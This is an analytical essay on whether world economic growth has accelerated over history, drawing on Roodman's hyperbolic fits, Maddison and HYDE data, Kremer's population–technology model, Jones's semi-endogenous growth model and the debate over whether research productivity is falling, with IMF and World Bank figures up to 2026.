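The economist William Nordhaus used the price of light to illustrate the problem. Suppose a light bulb costs as much to run as a candle but gives a hundred times as much light. The price of light has then fallen by 99%. But statisticians who follow the price of candles until people stop using them, and the price of bulbs after that, will record no fall, and so will underestimate the growth in real incomes. Nordhaus argued that omissions like this make standard measures grossly understate growth over the past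 two centuries.

De Long tried to correct for this by multiplying the rise in output per person since 1800 by four. About three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so only a quarter of today's range was available then. In some growth models, output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods. De Long admitted that the number four was somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment increases the rise in output per person between 1800 and 2000 from about 8.5-fold to 34-fold, and average growth from about 1.1% to 1.8% a year.

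Roodman left out De Long's adjustment for better and more varied goods because goods also improved in many places between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much. This is a serious problem for using De Long's preferred series to study acceleration. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before, so it creates a jump in growth at the date when many people already expect one.

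Newberry objects that people get used to what they have, so someone who grew up in 1800 would not miss modern goods as De Long would. But a bulb gives more light than a candle even if its owner takes it for granted. The objection is about happiness, which output does not measure.

Modern growth is probably faster than the standard figures show, but this does not mean it is still accelerating. If new goods have improved life by a similar percentage each year since 1800, counting them would raise the growth rate by about the same amount in every decade. The view that growth has been steady would then still be correct, but the rate would be higher.

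### How much the errors matter

Even very large errors in the early estimates would not erase the broad rise in growth. If output in the year 1 was really four times Roodman's figure, average growth from then until 1700 would be 0.01% a year. If it was only a quarter of his figure, growth would average 0.18%. World output grew by 3.9% a year between 1950 and 2019, about twenty times the higher of those rates.

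Roodman also tested how the fitted curve responds to errors in the data by lowering every figure by an amount that depended on HYDE's error range. This cut output by 63% in 10,000 BCE, by 53% in the year 1, and by only about 1% in modern times. B fell from 0.55 to 0.49, and the median date at which output becomes infinite moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising the old figures by the same factors gave a B of 0.62 and a date of 2043. With data ending in 2000, using De Long's series instead lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52. This change affects only output per person, since De Long and Roodman use nearly the same population figures.

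These results are reassuring about errors that all go in one direction. Moving every old figure up or down together makes the whole rise smaller or larger but leaves the curve smooth. However, errors can also distort the curve's shape, because the figure for one date may be too high while those for the dates around it are too low. Such errors can change whether growth seems to have sped up at all between two periods. The next table uses Roodman's output figures and, for the year 1, the same factor of about 2.1 as Roodman's test.

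| Change to the figures | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039% | 0.095% |
| All old figures lowered | 0.041% | 0.125% |
| All old figures raised | 0.036% | 0.066% |
| Only the year 1 lowered | 0.031% | 0.140% |
| Only the year 1 raised | 0.046% | 0.051% |

If all the figures change together, growth is still clearly faster in the second period. If only the figure for year 1 is raised, the difference nearly disappears. It is unlikely that only this figure is too low, because output in year 1 would then be well above the estimate for 1000, and the figures for the centuries in between would have to be too low as well. But researchers estimated output in those centuries in similar ways, so the estimates could easily share an error.

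One published estimate would change the shape of the series even more. De Long mentions that Kenneth Blaxter put the population around 5000 BCE at some eight times other authors' figures, or about 40 million instead of the usual 5 million. If 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, as in the usual series, Blaxter's estimate implies that population growth slowed from 0.046% a year before 5000 BCE to 0.029% a year between then and the year 1. With the usual 5 million, growth sped up about fifteenfold. Blaxter may well be wrong, but that large acceleration depends on a figure for 5000 BCE that nobody has been able to check.

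An error of this kind would probably not change Roodman's B much, because growth has accelerated so much since 1700 and the model gives old figures less weight. It would matter more to the dispute between Garfinkel and Christiano about whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution, which depends almost entirely on how the early figures change over time.

### Newer reconstructions

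The Maddison Project has continued to revise the figures for output per person. The University of Groningen lists four releases. The latest, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, covers 169 countries and runs to 2022. HYDE also has a newer version, 3.3, with updated population estimates, according to Baselight's *History Database Of The Global Environment*.

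Choosing which year's prices to use is a recurring problem when comparing countries. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, kept Maddison's 1990 price comparisons for most of the record but used the 2011 comparisons for the years after 1990. In a chapter for the OECD, they found that working backwards from 2011 prices would make Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820, probably because oil was so expensive in 2011. The 1990 prices also matched independent comparisons of past incomes more closely.

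The same chapter grades the data from 1, for official statistics, to 4, for estimates from a range of indirect evidence. Every region gets a 1 for 1950, but for 1820 three of the eight regions get a 3 and five get a 4. Estimated output per person in Sub-Saharan Africa is exactly $800 (in 2011 dollars) in 1820, 1850 and 1870, which looks much like Maddison's old practice of filling gaps with a round number near subsistence.

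The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that the new release has series for 13 countries that go back centuries before the industrial revolution. These series show pockets of earlier growth, but the centre says the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. That date needs some caution because 1820 is also the first year for which Bolt and van Zanden can estimate income levels in every major region, and data from 13 countries cannot show how the world average changed before then.

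New work on China could change the estimate of world growth before 1820. Maddison gave China the same $600 a head at every date from 1300 to 1820. Two independent teams have since found that Chinese output per person fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. If it fell to $600, it must have started at about $900. China had 23% of the world's people in 1700, so putting $900 into Maddison's table for that year raises the world average from $615 to about $684. World output per person then falls by about 2% between 1700 and 1820 instead of rising by 8%.

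## How much of the speed-up came from population

World output grew by about 0.04% a year in the first millennium and by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Part of that rise came from faster population growth and part from faster growth in output per person. The figures from before 1820 are too unreliable to divide the rise precisely between the two, but most of it happened after 1820, when the records are much better.

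### Growth in nine periods

The growth rates below all come from Roodman's series, which gives population, output per person and total output for each of these dates.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output | Population's share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.05% | −0.003% | 0.04% | 107% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.17% | 61% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.04% | 0.31% | 87% |
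| 1820–1870 | 0.41% | 0.43% | 0.84% | 48% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.79% | 1.30% | 2.11% | 38% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 0.84% | 1.78% | 53% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.93% | 2.92% | 4.91% | 40% |
| 1973–2000 | 1.63% | 1.47% | 3.13% | 53% |
| 2000–2019 | 1.20% | 2.49% | 3.72% | 33% |

The row for 1870–1913 shows how to calculate the shares. Population rose from 1,276 million to 1,793 million, or by a factor of 1.405. Output per person rose from $884 to $1,543, or by a factor of 1.745. Total output therefore grew by a factor of 1.405 × 1.745 = 2.453.

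Over a period this long, one cannot ignore the product of the two increases. Population rose by about 41% and output per person by about 75%, but total output rose by 145%, about 30 points more than the two together. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 1.405 + ln 1.745 = ln 2.453

0.340 + 0.557 = 0.897

Population's share is 0.340 / 0.897, or 38%. Dividing 0.897 by 43 years gives 0.0209 a year, and e^0.0209 is 1.0211, so output grew by 2.11% a year. In the first row, the share is above 100% because output per person fell slightly.

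Population's share of output growth depends heavily on the dates chosen. *The World Economy*, the OECD Development Centre's summary of Maddison's work, reports that population rose 22-fold over the past millennium and income per person 13-fold, so population accounts for 55% of the growth. In Roodman's series, the share is 81% between the years 1 and 1820 and 43% between 1820 and 2019.

### Which part sped up

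Population growth can account for most of the growth in total output in two successive periods without explaining why output grew faster in the second. Explaining the speed-up requires comparing how much the growth rates of population and output per person changed between the periods.

Before 1820, the speed-up came mostly from population. Growth in total output rose by about 0.27 percentage points between the first millennium and 1500–1820, and faster population growth accounted for roughly five-sixths of that increase. Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003) describes growth in these centuries as "largely extensive", meaning that output rose mainly because there were more people.

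The order of events before 1820 is less certain. In the table, growth per person slows after 1500, and population accounts for all of the rise in total growth from then on. But this depends on the estimate of output per person in 1500, which is $625 in Roodman's series after revisions for Western Europe. Maddison's last estimate was $566. With Maddison's figure, growth per person speeds up after 1500, from 0.04% to 0.07% a year, and population's share of the rise since the first millennium falls to about three-quarters.

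After 1820, output per person became more important. Its faster growth contributed about three-quarters of the rise in total output growth from 1500–1820 to 1820–1870, and a little over two-thirds of the further rise in 1870–1913. Total output then grew more slowly in 1913–1950, a period with two world wars and the Great Depression. Population growth kept rising, so the slowdown came entirely from output per person.

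Output growth then made its largest jump, from 1.8% a year to 4.9%. Output per person contributed about two-thirds of the increase and population one-third, but part of the jump was recovery from an unusually bad period. Compared with 1870–1913 instead, population accounts for about two-fifths of the rise. Population growth and growth in output per person each more than doubled from that earlier period, which makes this the clearest case of both speeding up together.

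After 1973, growth in output per person fell by half and then recovered most of the loss, while population growth fell in both periods. The small rise in total output growth after 2000 therefore came entirely from output per person.

Most of the modern rise in total growth came from output per person, not population. If population had kept growing at its 1500–1820 rate of 0.27% a year and output per person had grown as it actually did, total growth would have reached about 3.2% a year in 1950–1973, ten times the rate before 1820. If output per person had kept growing at its old rate of 0.04% a year and population had grown as it actually did, total growth would never have reached 2%. These calculations assume that changing one rate would not have affected the other, which is doubtful if more people also meant more inventions.

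### Separate fits to population and output per person

Roodman also fitted the growth model to population and to output per person separately, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He fitted output per person once for the world and once for France, which represented the frontier economy because it was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has unusually long records.

| Series | Scale exponent B (standard error) | Median explosion year, starting from 10,000 BCE | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 |
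|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.55 (0.05) | 1527 | 2047 |
| Population | 0.56 (0.07) | 1831 | 2175 |
| World output per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 6822 BCE | 2028 |
| French output per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 6674 BCE | 2065 |

B is almost the same for population as for total output, because the early output figures mostly reflect population. Population's explosion date is over a century later, though, because its growth has slowed so much. The formula for the time to a singularity gives almost the same date from B and the growth rate alone. If the singularity is 156 years away and B is 0.56, population growth in 2019 should be about 1.1%, as the data show. Population growth would have had to start rising again to stay on that curve, but it has kept falling.

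The model fits output per person badly. Half of the simulated histories, for the world and for France, reach infinite income by about 6600 BCE. This happens because world output per person rose by less than 80% in the nearly 12,000 years before 1820 and then almost 14-fold in the next two centuries. A smooth curve can turn that sharply only if B is large. At a B of 1.70, each doubling of income more than triples its growth rate, so a modest run of good luck is enough to set off explosive growth.

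The fitted equation also overstates growth in the distant past. At an income of $400 per person, it implies growth of about 0.017% a year. In Roodman's series, income per person grew at less than a tenth of that rate between 10,000 BCE and the year 1.

World output per person would now have to be growing by nearly 40% a year to fit the curve, which has a B of 1.70 and a date of 2028, about a year and a half away. It is actually growing by 2% to 3% a year. The date is only a median with a standard error of five years, but the present growth rate is far below the curve's.

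France is an even clearer case against a smooth acceleration. French output per person was $1,853 in 1400 and $1,867 in 1820, in 2011 dollars. By 2019 it was 21 times as high. Growth averaged 4.0% a year in 1950–1973, then fell to 1.8% in 1973–2000 and 0.7% in 2000–2019. An equation in which higher income always brings faster growth cannot reproduce both the four flat centuries and the recent slowdown.

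These results fit a single speed-up in growth per person better than continuous acceleration. The evidence is weaker than the dates make it seem, because Roodman considers the model unsuitable for output per person. The model has a single variable, which must contribute to its own growth. Total output does this because a society can spend it on raising more children, building machines and paying researchers, all of which increase later output. Output per person is a ratio of two quantities that each grow for their own reasons, so it cannot contribute to its own growth in the same way. A model with separate equations for people and technology might fit both series.

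### The slowdown since the 1960s

Roodman's series has yearly figures from 1950, so the table below follows the recent period by decade. The last column shows how fast the world economy should have grown given its size, according to the equation Roodman fitted to total output. For example, world output in 1960 was $8,407 billion. Raising 8,407 to the power of 0.552 gives about 147, and multiplying that by the fitted pace of 0.000147 gives 2.2% a year.

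| Decade | Population | Output per person | Total output | Fitted rate at start of decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–70 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–80 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–10 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–19 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Total output and population both grew fastest in the 1960s. World output doubled in 14 years between 1959 and 1973, the shortest doubling on record. The previous doubling took about 30 years, and the next two took 23 and 19. Output per person has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1960. That growth rate started high, fell in the 1980s and then recovered, but it has shown no upward trend.

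In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued from this kind of evidence that growth stopped accelerating around 1960, after doubling times had been getting shorter for most of history. He attributed the change to the demographic transition, which broke the feedback loop between output, population and ideas.

The date is about right for total output, but the explanation does not fit the first part of the slowdown. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, total growth fell by nearly two percentage points, and almost nine-tenths of that fall was in output per person. Falling fertility could not yet have caused this through a shortage of inventors, because any children not born in the late 1960s would have been too young to invent anything in the 1970s. Higher oil prices and the end of rapid catch-up growth in Western Europe and Japan are more plausible causes.

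Population accounts for more of the slowdown when growth is compared over a longer period. Total growth was about one and a half percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the 1960s, and slower population growth made up a little over half of that difference. By the 2010s, fertility had been falling for long enough to affect the number of researchers too, so Alexander's mechanism may have become more important over time.

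The philosopher Magnus Vinding also thinks that the fastest growth may be in the past, partly because some important technologies are close to their physical limits. Electric motors turn about 90% of their energy into motion, and messages cross the world at close to the speed of light. Other technologies are still far from their limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but present ones deliver about four. These examples are a poor guide to future growth, because nobody knows how much of future output depends on technologies near their limits and how much on those far from them.

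Vinding's better argument is that growth has slowed since 1965 even though world output has doubled about three times. Under Roodman's rule, with B at 0.55, those doublings should have made growth about three times as fast. The mismatch is a serious failure for a rule that is supposed to apply throughout history.

Unusually fast growth in the 1960s explains at most part of the later slowdown. Actual growth in that decade was more than twice the fitted rate (last column of the table), so some slowing afterwards would bring the economy back towards the curve. But actual growth fell below the fitted rate in the 1980s, and the gap has mostly widened since. By 2019 the equation implies growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Roodman likewise found that each observation after 1960 was lower in the model's predicted range than the one before.

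Another reply is that a few decades are a short period to judge from. Someone in 1950 would have seen world growth fall from 2.1% to 1.8% over the previous 37 years and might have concluded that the acceleration was over, but growth then more than doubled. Roodman therefore finds it hard to rule out that the steady growth of the industrial era is a temporary departure from the long-run curve, lasting a century or so, but also allows that it could be the start of a lasting slowdown.

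The example of 1950 is less reassuring when measured in doublings, because output did not quite double between 1913 and 1950. But Roodman's series contains an older lull that lasted about as many doublings as the present one. Output grew by 0.07% a year between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and slightly more slowly in each of the next two millennia, so it doubled almost three times between 4000 and 1000 BCE. Growth then rose to 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BCE.

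That precedent is weak evidence because it rests on population figures from a single atlas. It also fits the step view at least as well as the continuous one, since on the step view growth should stay level for several doublings within an era. The recent record is therefore good evidence that growth does not rise steadily with the size of the economy, but it doesn't rule out another speed-up.

### Growth up to 2026

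Later figures show no sign of a new acceleration. World output grew by an average of 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2017, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026). The yearly figures for 2018 to 2025 average 3.0%, including the pandemic slump of 2020 and the rebound in 2021.

According to the IMF, growth in output per person rose slightly between the same periods, from 1.8% to 2.0% a year, but this rise may not be real. If total output grew by 3.3% a year in the earlier decade and output per person by 1.8%, population must have grown by about 1.5% a year, but it grew by only about 1.2%. In Roodman's series, output per person grew by 2.1% a year from 2007 to 2017, which would mean no rise at all. Growth per person has stayed steady since the 1990s, even though individual economies changed a great deal (Our World in Data, 2025).

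Growth in output per person has not sped up at the economic frontier either. In the IMF's figures, US output per person grew by an average of about 1.8% a year from 2018 to 2025, close to its average over the past two centuries.

The IMF's October 2026 forecast puts world output growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, ABC News reported. The IMF expects world growth to recover to 3.4% in 2027, according to Hou Xintong (2026) in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The ABC News headline says that economies will slow in 2027, but this does not apply to the world total.

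The IMF's April forecast of 2.7% growth in output per person in 2026, the highest since 2022, could easily mislead. Total output is forecast to grow by only 3.1%, which would mean that world population was growing by just 0.4% a year, about half the actual rate. The same table shows output per person rising by 4.4% in the Middle East and Central Asia, where total output rises by only 1.9%. The likely reason is that the IMF made no 2026 forecast for several poor countries, including Afghanistan, and leaving poor countries out of an average raises it even if nobody gets richer. Subtracting actual population growth from total growth gives a little over 2% per person, in line with recent decades.

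In June 2026 the World Bank expected world growth of only 2.5% that year, the slowest outside a recession in nearly 20 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*. Most of the gap between this and the IMF's higher figure arises because the World Bank adds countries together using market exchange rates. The IMF's own April forecast on that basis was 2.6%. The World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient* says that growth forecasts for 2026 have stayed largely intact despite a major oil shock in the Middle East.

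Heavy investment in AI has helped to offset that shock. But the IMF concluded that "the global economy is not simply slowing or accelerating", as quoted by ABC News, because growth is moving towards countries that benefit from AI spending and away from those most exposed to expensive energy. Only 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. So far, AI has raised growth mainly through spending on chips, data centres and other equipment. Hou reports that the IMF considers it an open question whether this spending will lead to faster productivity growth.

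Population growth has continued to slow. The world's population, now about 8.3 billion, is growing by a little over 0.8% a year, less than half the rate of the 1960s. Matching the 1960s' total output growth of 5.0% a year would now require output per person to grow by about 4.2% a year, faster than in any period or decade in the tables above.

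## Whether population growth distorts the picture or drives growth

Total output can grow just because there are more people, and dividing it by population seems to remove this distortion. In a Malthusian economy, however, it also removes the evidence of technical progress, because better technology mostly adds people. The average person ends up equally poor whether a millennium brings rapid invention or none.

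That objection requires only that technology affects population, while the continuous view also requires that population affects technology.

### Why one person's idea can benefit everyone

The second link depends on an unusual property of ideas. Economists call them non-rival, because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains this by comparing computers with software. A million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it.

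A manufacturer can double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers, without inventing the product again. So doubling everything except ideas doubles output, and doubling ideas as well more than doubles it. Because everyone can use the same idea, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. If the number of farmers doubles and the number of tractors stays the same, each farmer has half as many tractors, but a better way of rotating crops still works as well for each of them.

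If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, which everyone can use, but it also has more people sharing the same land.

### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put both effects into one model. Output depends on technology (A), population (p) and land (T):

output = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

The amount of land never changes, so Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing by p then gives

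output per person = A / p^(1−α)

The exponent 1−α is land's share of output. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of this share. With that value, doubling the population lowers output per person by about 21%.

The next assumption comes from Malthus. Population grows when output per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, and Kremer simplifies by letting it adjust at once. Output per person therefore always equals the subsistence level, ȳ:

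A / p^(1−α) = ȳ

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If land's share is one-third, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so technology twice as good supports eight times as many people. In terms of growth rates,

population growth = technology growth / (1−α)

Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage. If g is research productivity per person,

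technology growth = g × p

Putting this into the previous equation gives

population growth = g × p / (1−α)

Since g and α are constants, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1, close to what Kremer found in his regressions.

The production equation also shows how poorly the usual measures can track technology. The rows below all give land a share of one-third.

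| Case | Technology growth | Population growth | Growth of total output | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence, slow invention | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Subsistence, faster invention | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Rapid invention, growing population | 1% | 2% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Rapid invention, constant population | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Between the first two rows, invention speeds up fivefold while output per person stays flat. Between the last two, invention stays at the same pace, but growth in total output falls by more than half and growth in output per person triples. The Malthusian objection is therefore right about the distant past. Flat incomes before 1800 don't show that technology stood still or progressed steadily.

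Technology could also have sped up independently of population if each invention made the next one easier. Kremer points out that for this to match the historical record, technology's growth rate would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have made it improve eight times as fast, which did not happen. Organised science has probably made inventions build on each other more strongly than they did in the past, so a weakening of this effect is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

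### Regions cut off by the sea

Comparing countries today is a poor test of whether population drives technology, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer because it could use technology from around the world. A fair test would compare regions that could not learn from each other.

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island nearby. If all five began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should therefore have had better technology and denser populations by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

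| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this ranking among the four surviving regions would be one in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it one in 120.

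Those odds are less impressive than they look because larger regions have more climates and more plant and animal species that people might domesticate, as well as more people. The ranking could have been the same even if the number of inventors made no difference, and five regions are too few to separate the explanations.

The model fits the population figures less well than the ranking. It predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density. To reach 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, it also requires an implausibly fast pace of invention. At that pace, the Old World's population would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite before 1580. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer notes that starting with 10 million people and treating the world as a single region would cut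 the required pace by about three quarters, but this removes the isolation the test depends on.

Tasmania is a difficult case for a different reason. Technology in the basic model can only improve, but Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools during 10,000 years of isolation, which the Discover article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes as the longest in known human history. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained such losses with a model of how people learn skills. According to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), he concluded that the island's population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills.

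Tasmania's population before European settlement is not well known. Colonists' estimates ran from 2,000 to 20,000, and the highest would make Tasmania about eleven times as densely populated as the mainland. Even if Henrich is right that preserving skills requires a minimum number of people, that is a much weaker claim than Kremer's, which is that technology improves in proportion to population. The isolated regions are good evidence that very small societies are at a disadvantage, but they do not show that a world of 400 million people invents twice as fast as one of 200 million.

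A larger population can also slow invention by making people poorer. Kremer allows each person's chance of inventing to rise with income, which may help explain why China and India produced few inventions for their size in recent centuries. When land's share of output is one-third, an accidental rise in population would reduce total invention only if that chance rose faster than the cube of income. The long-run link still holds under this assumption, because population in the model grows in response to better technology, and that technology keeps incomes from falling.

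### How the demographic transition breaks the loop

In the simple model, more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output further. This cycle cannot continue once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, and output per person then starts to rise. If land's share is one-third and technology improves by 1% a year, population must grow by 3% a year to keep people at subsistence, but world population growth has never exceeded 2.3%.

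Kremer's fuller model lets population take time to adjust, so income rises slowly from early on. Population growth increases with income at first, then falls once people are rich enough, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. Extra output then no longer leads to extra people. The model therefore produces both the long acceleration in population growth and the later slowdown, without famine or collapse.

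Technological progress may keep speeding up for a while after population growth slows, because the population is still growing. What happens in the long run depends on whether a constant number of researchers can keep improving technology by the same percentage every year. Kremer assumes in his simple model that they can.

### Jones's semi-endogenous model

Jones assumes that they cannot. In Jones's model, growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. In simplified form, it has three equations:

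output per person = a constant × A^σ

technology growth = R^λ / A^β

R = s × population

R is the number of researchers and s is their share of the population. The exponent σ sets how much ideas raise output, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β sets how quickly further percentage gains in technology become harder. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. If β is above 0, the growth rate falls as A rises unless the number of researchers also rises.

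For technology to grow at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. If s is constant, the number of researchers grows at the same rate as population, n, so

λ × n = β × technology growth

technology growth = (λ / β) × n

Output per person grows σ times as fast as technology. Writing γ for λσ/β, the result is

long-run growth of output per person = γ × n

Jones uses a γ of one-third, which is consistent with American data, although other values are possible. Population growth of 1% a year then raises output per person by about 0.33% a year. Over 70 years, population doubles, output per person rises by 26% and total output becomes two and a half times as large. Most of the growth in total output still comes directly from having more people, although population growth is also the ultimate cause of the gain per person.

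If population stops growing, long-run growth per person falls to zero. If it shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology is improving by 1% a year when the number of researchers begins to fall by 1% a year, with β at 3 and λ at 1. Jones's formula then gives

final technology = present technology × (1 + 3 × 1% / 1%)^(1/3)

This is about 59% above the present level, and technology would never exceed it. A model in which β is 0 also reaches a ceiling if the number of researchers keeps falling.

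### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether β is above 0 by dividing the growth rate of something researchers were trying to improve by the amount of research that went into it. The density of computer chips, for example, rose by about 35% a year for decades, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The percentage gain per researcher therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

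They found the same pattern in most other areas. Research productivity fell by 4% to 6% a year in agriculture and declined in more than 85% of the listed companies they studied, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Research on breast cancer seems to have become easier before it became harder. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved every 13 years, as quoted by Warsh in *The great productivity stagnation*. At that rate, research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

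Relative to progress, ideas became harder to find most slowly in computer chips, the most famous example. Jones gives β as about 0.2 for chips, which means research productivity fell by only 13% each time chip density doubled. β is about 3 for the whole US economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

The size of β also matters for the distant past. Putting Jones's research equation into Kremer's Malthusian economy changes the scale exponent for population from 1 to

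B = λ − β × land's share of output

With λ at 1 and land's share at one-third, a β of 1 gives a B of 0.67, so population growth still accelerates. A β of 3 gives a B of 0, which is ordinary exponential growth. If land's share is only a tenth, as in one of Kremer's illustrations that includes capital, a β of 3 still gives a B of 0.7. So growth could have accelerated even if ideas were getting harder to find throughout history, unless they got harder to find very quickly and land was very important. But β for modern American research may be a poor guide to β for ancient farming.

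Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the modern evidence in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They object that Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and other factors. They instead linked patents to census records for US companies from 1977 to 2021 and studied separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth.

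Patents per dollar of research spending, after inflation, rose over the period. Earlier studies had found a decline, and Fort and colleagues also found one among publicly listed companies, but not among all companies. When a company increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end. Companies whose patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this link strengthened over time. The slowdown appeared in the part of growth that a company's own patents did not explain, possibly because companies now benefit less from each other's ideas. An article in Asterisk similarly argues that markets have become worse at turning new technology into productivity, because innovative companies struggle to gain market share.

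Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because many inventions are never patented and companies may have become more willing to apply for patents. Fort and colleagues partly address this by counting citations and unusually novel patents, which also rose relative to research spending.

A greater difficulty is that the two studies measure different things. Suppose technology stands at 100 and ten researchers add one unit a year, a gain of 1%. When technology reaches 200, the same ten still add one unit a year, but that is now a gain of only 0.5%. Ideas per researcher have not changed, yet research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has halved. In Jones's equation with λ at 1, new ideas per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), which rises over time if β is between 0 and 1. A rise in patents per dollar is therefore evidence against a β of 3 but not against Jones's main result,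 which requires only that β be above 0.

Fort and colleagues also report that the growth rate of the total patent stock rose, with large swings. For β to be 0, that rate would have to rise in proportion to research spending, which roughly tripled. The evidence that a constant research effort cannot sustain constant percentage growth remains fairly strong, but the estimate of how quickly research gets harder is much less secure. Fort and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu that explains falling research productivity differently. As research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, so average productivity falls temporarily even if ideas are no harder to find.

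Philippon finds that productivity gains have stayed roughly constant in absolute size, which fits better with a high β. Research effort has grown many times over, so if yearly gains are constant, each researcher now adds less to productivity, even in absolute terms.

### Why growth per person may have stayed steady

Roodman raises a serious problem for the idea that population growth determines how fast output per person grows. US population growth has fallen to about a quarter of its 1820s rate, but output per person has kept growing at much the same average rate. This is partly because Americans use ideas from other countries, so the number of researchers worldwide matters more than the number in the United States, and partly because research and education expanded much faster than population.

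Jones breaks down US growth per person since about 1950, roughly 2% a year, as follows.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Only the last of these can continue indefinitely. Average schooling in the United States rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century and has since levelled off. The share of people in research can keep rising for a long time, but not past 100%. In the very long run, Jones's model implies that output per person will grow by about 0.3% a year instead of 2%, assuming population keeps growing by 1% a year.

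The figure for research is rough because it depends on assumptions. Jones estimated that new ideas added one percentage point to growth, assumed a γ of one-third, and concluded that total research effort must have grown by 3% a year. That is plausible because research employment in the rich countries of the OECD grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003. The model can explain how growth stayed well above its long-run rate, but not why the five contributions added up to about 2% decade after decade, which looks like a coincidence.

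Research effort may already be growing more slowly. After 2003, growth in research employment fell from 3.4% to 2.1% a year in the United States and from 4.1% to 2.8% in the OECD. The slowdown nearly disappears when China and Russia are included, though some Chinese research has gone into catching up rather than making discoveries.

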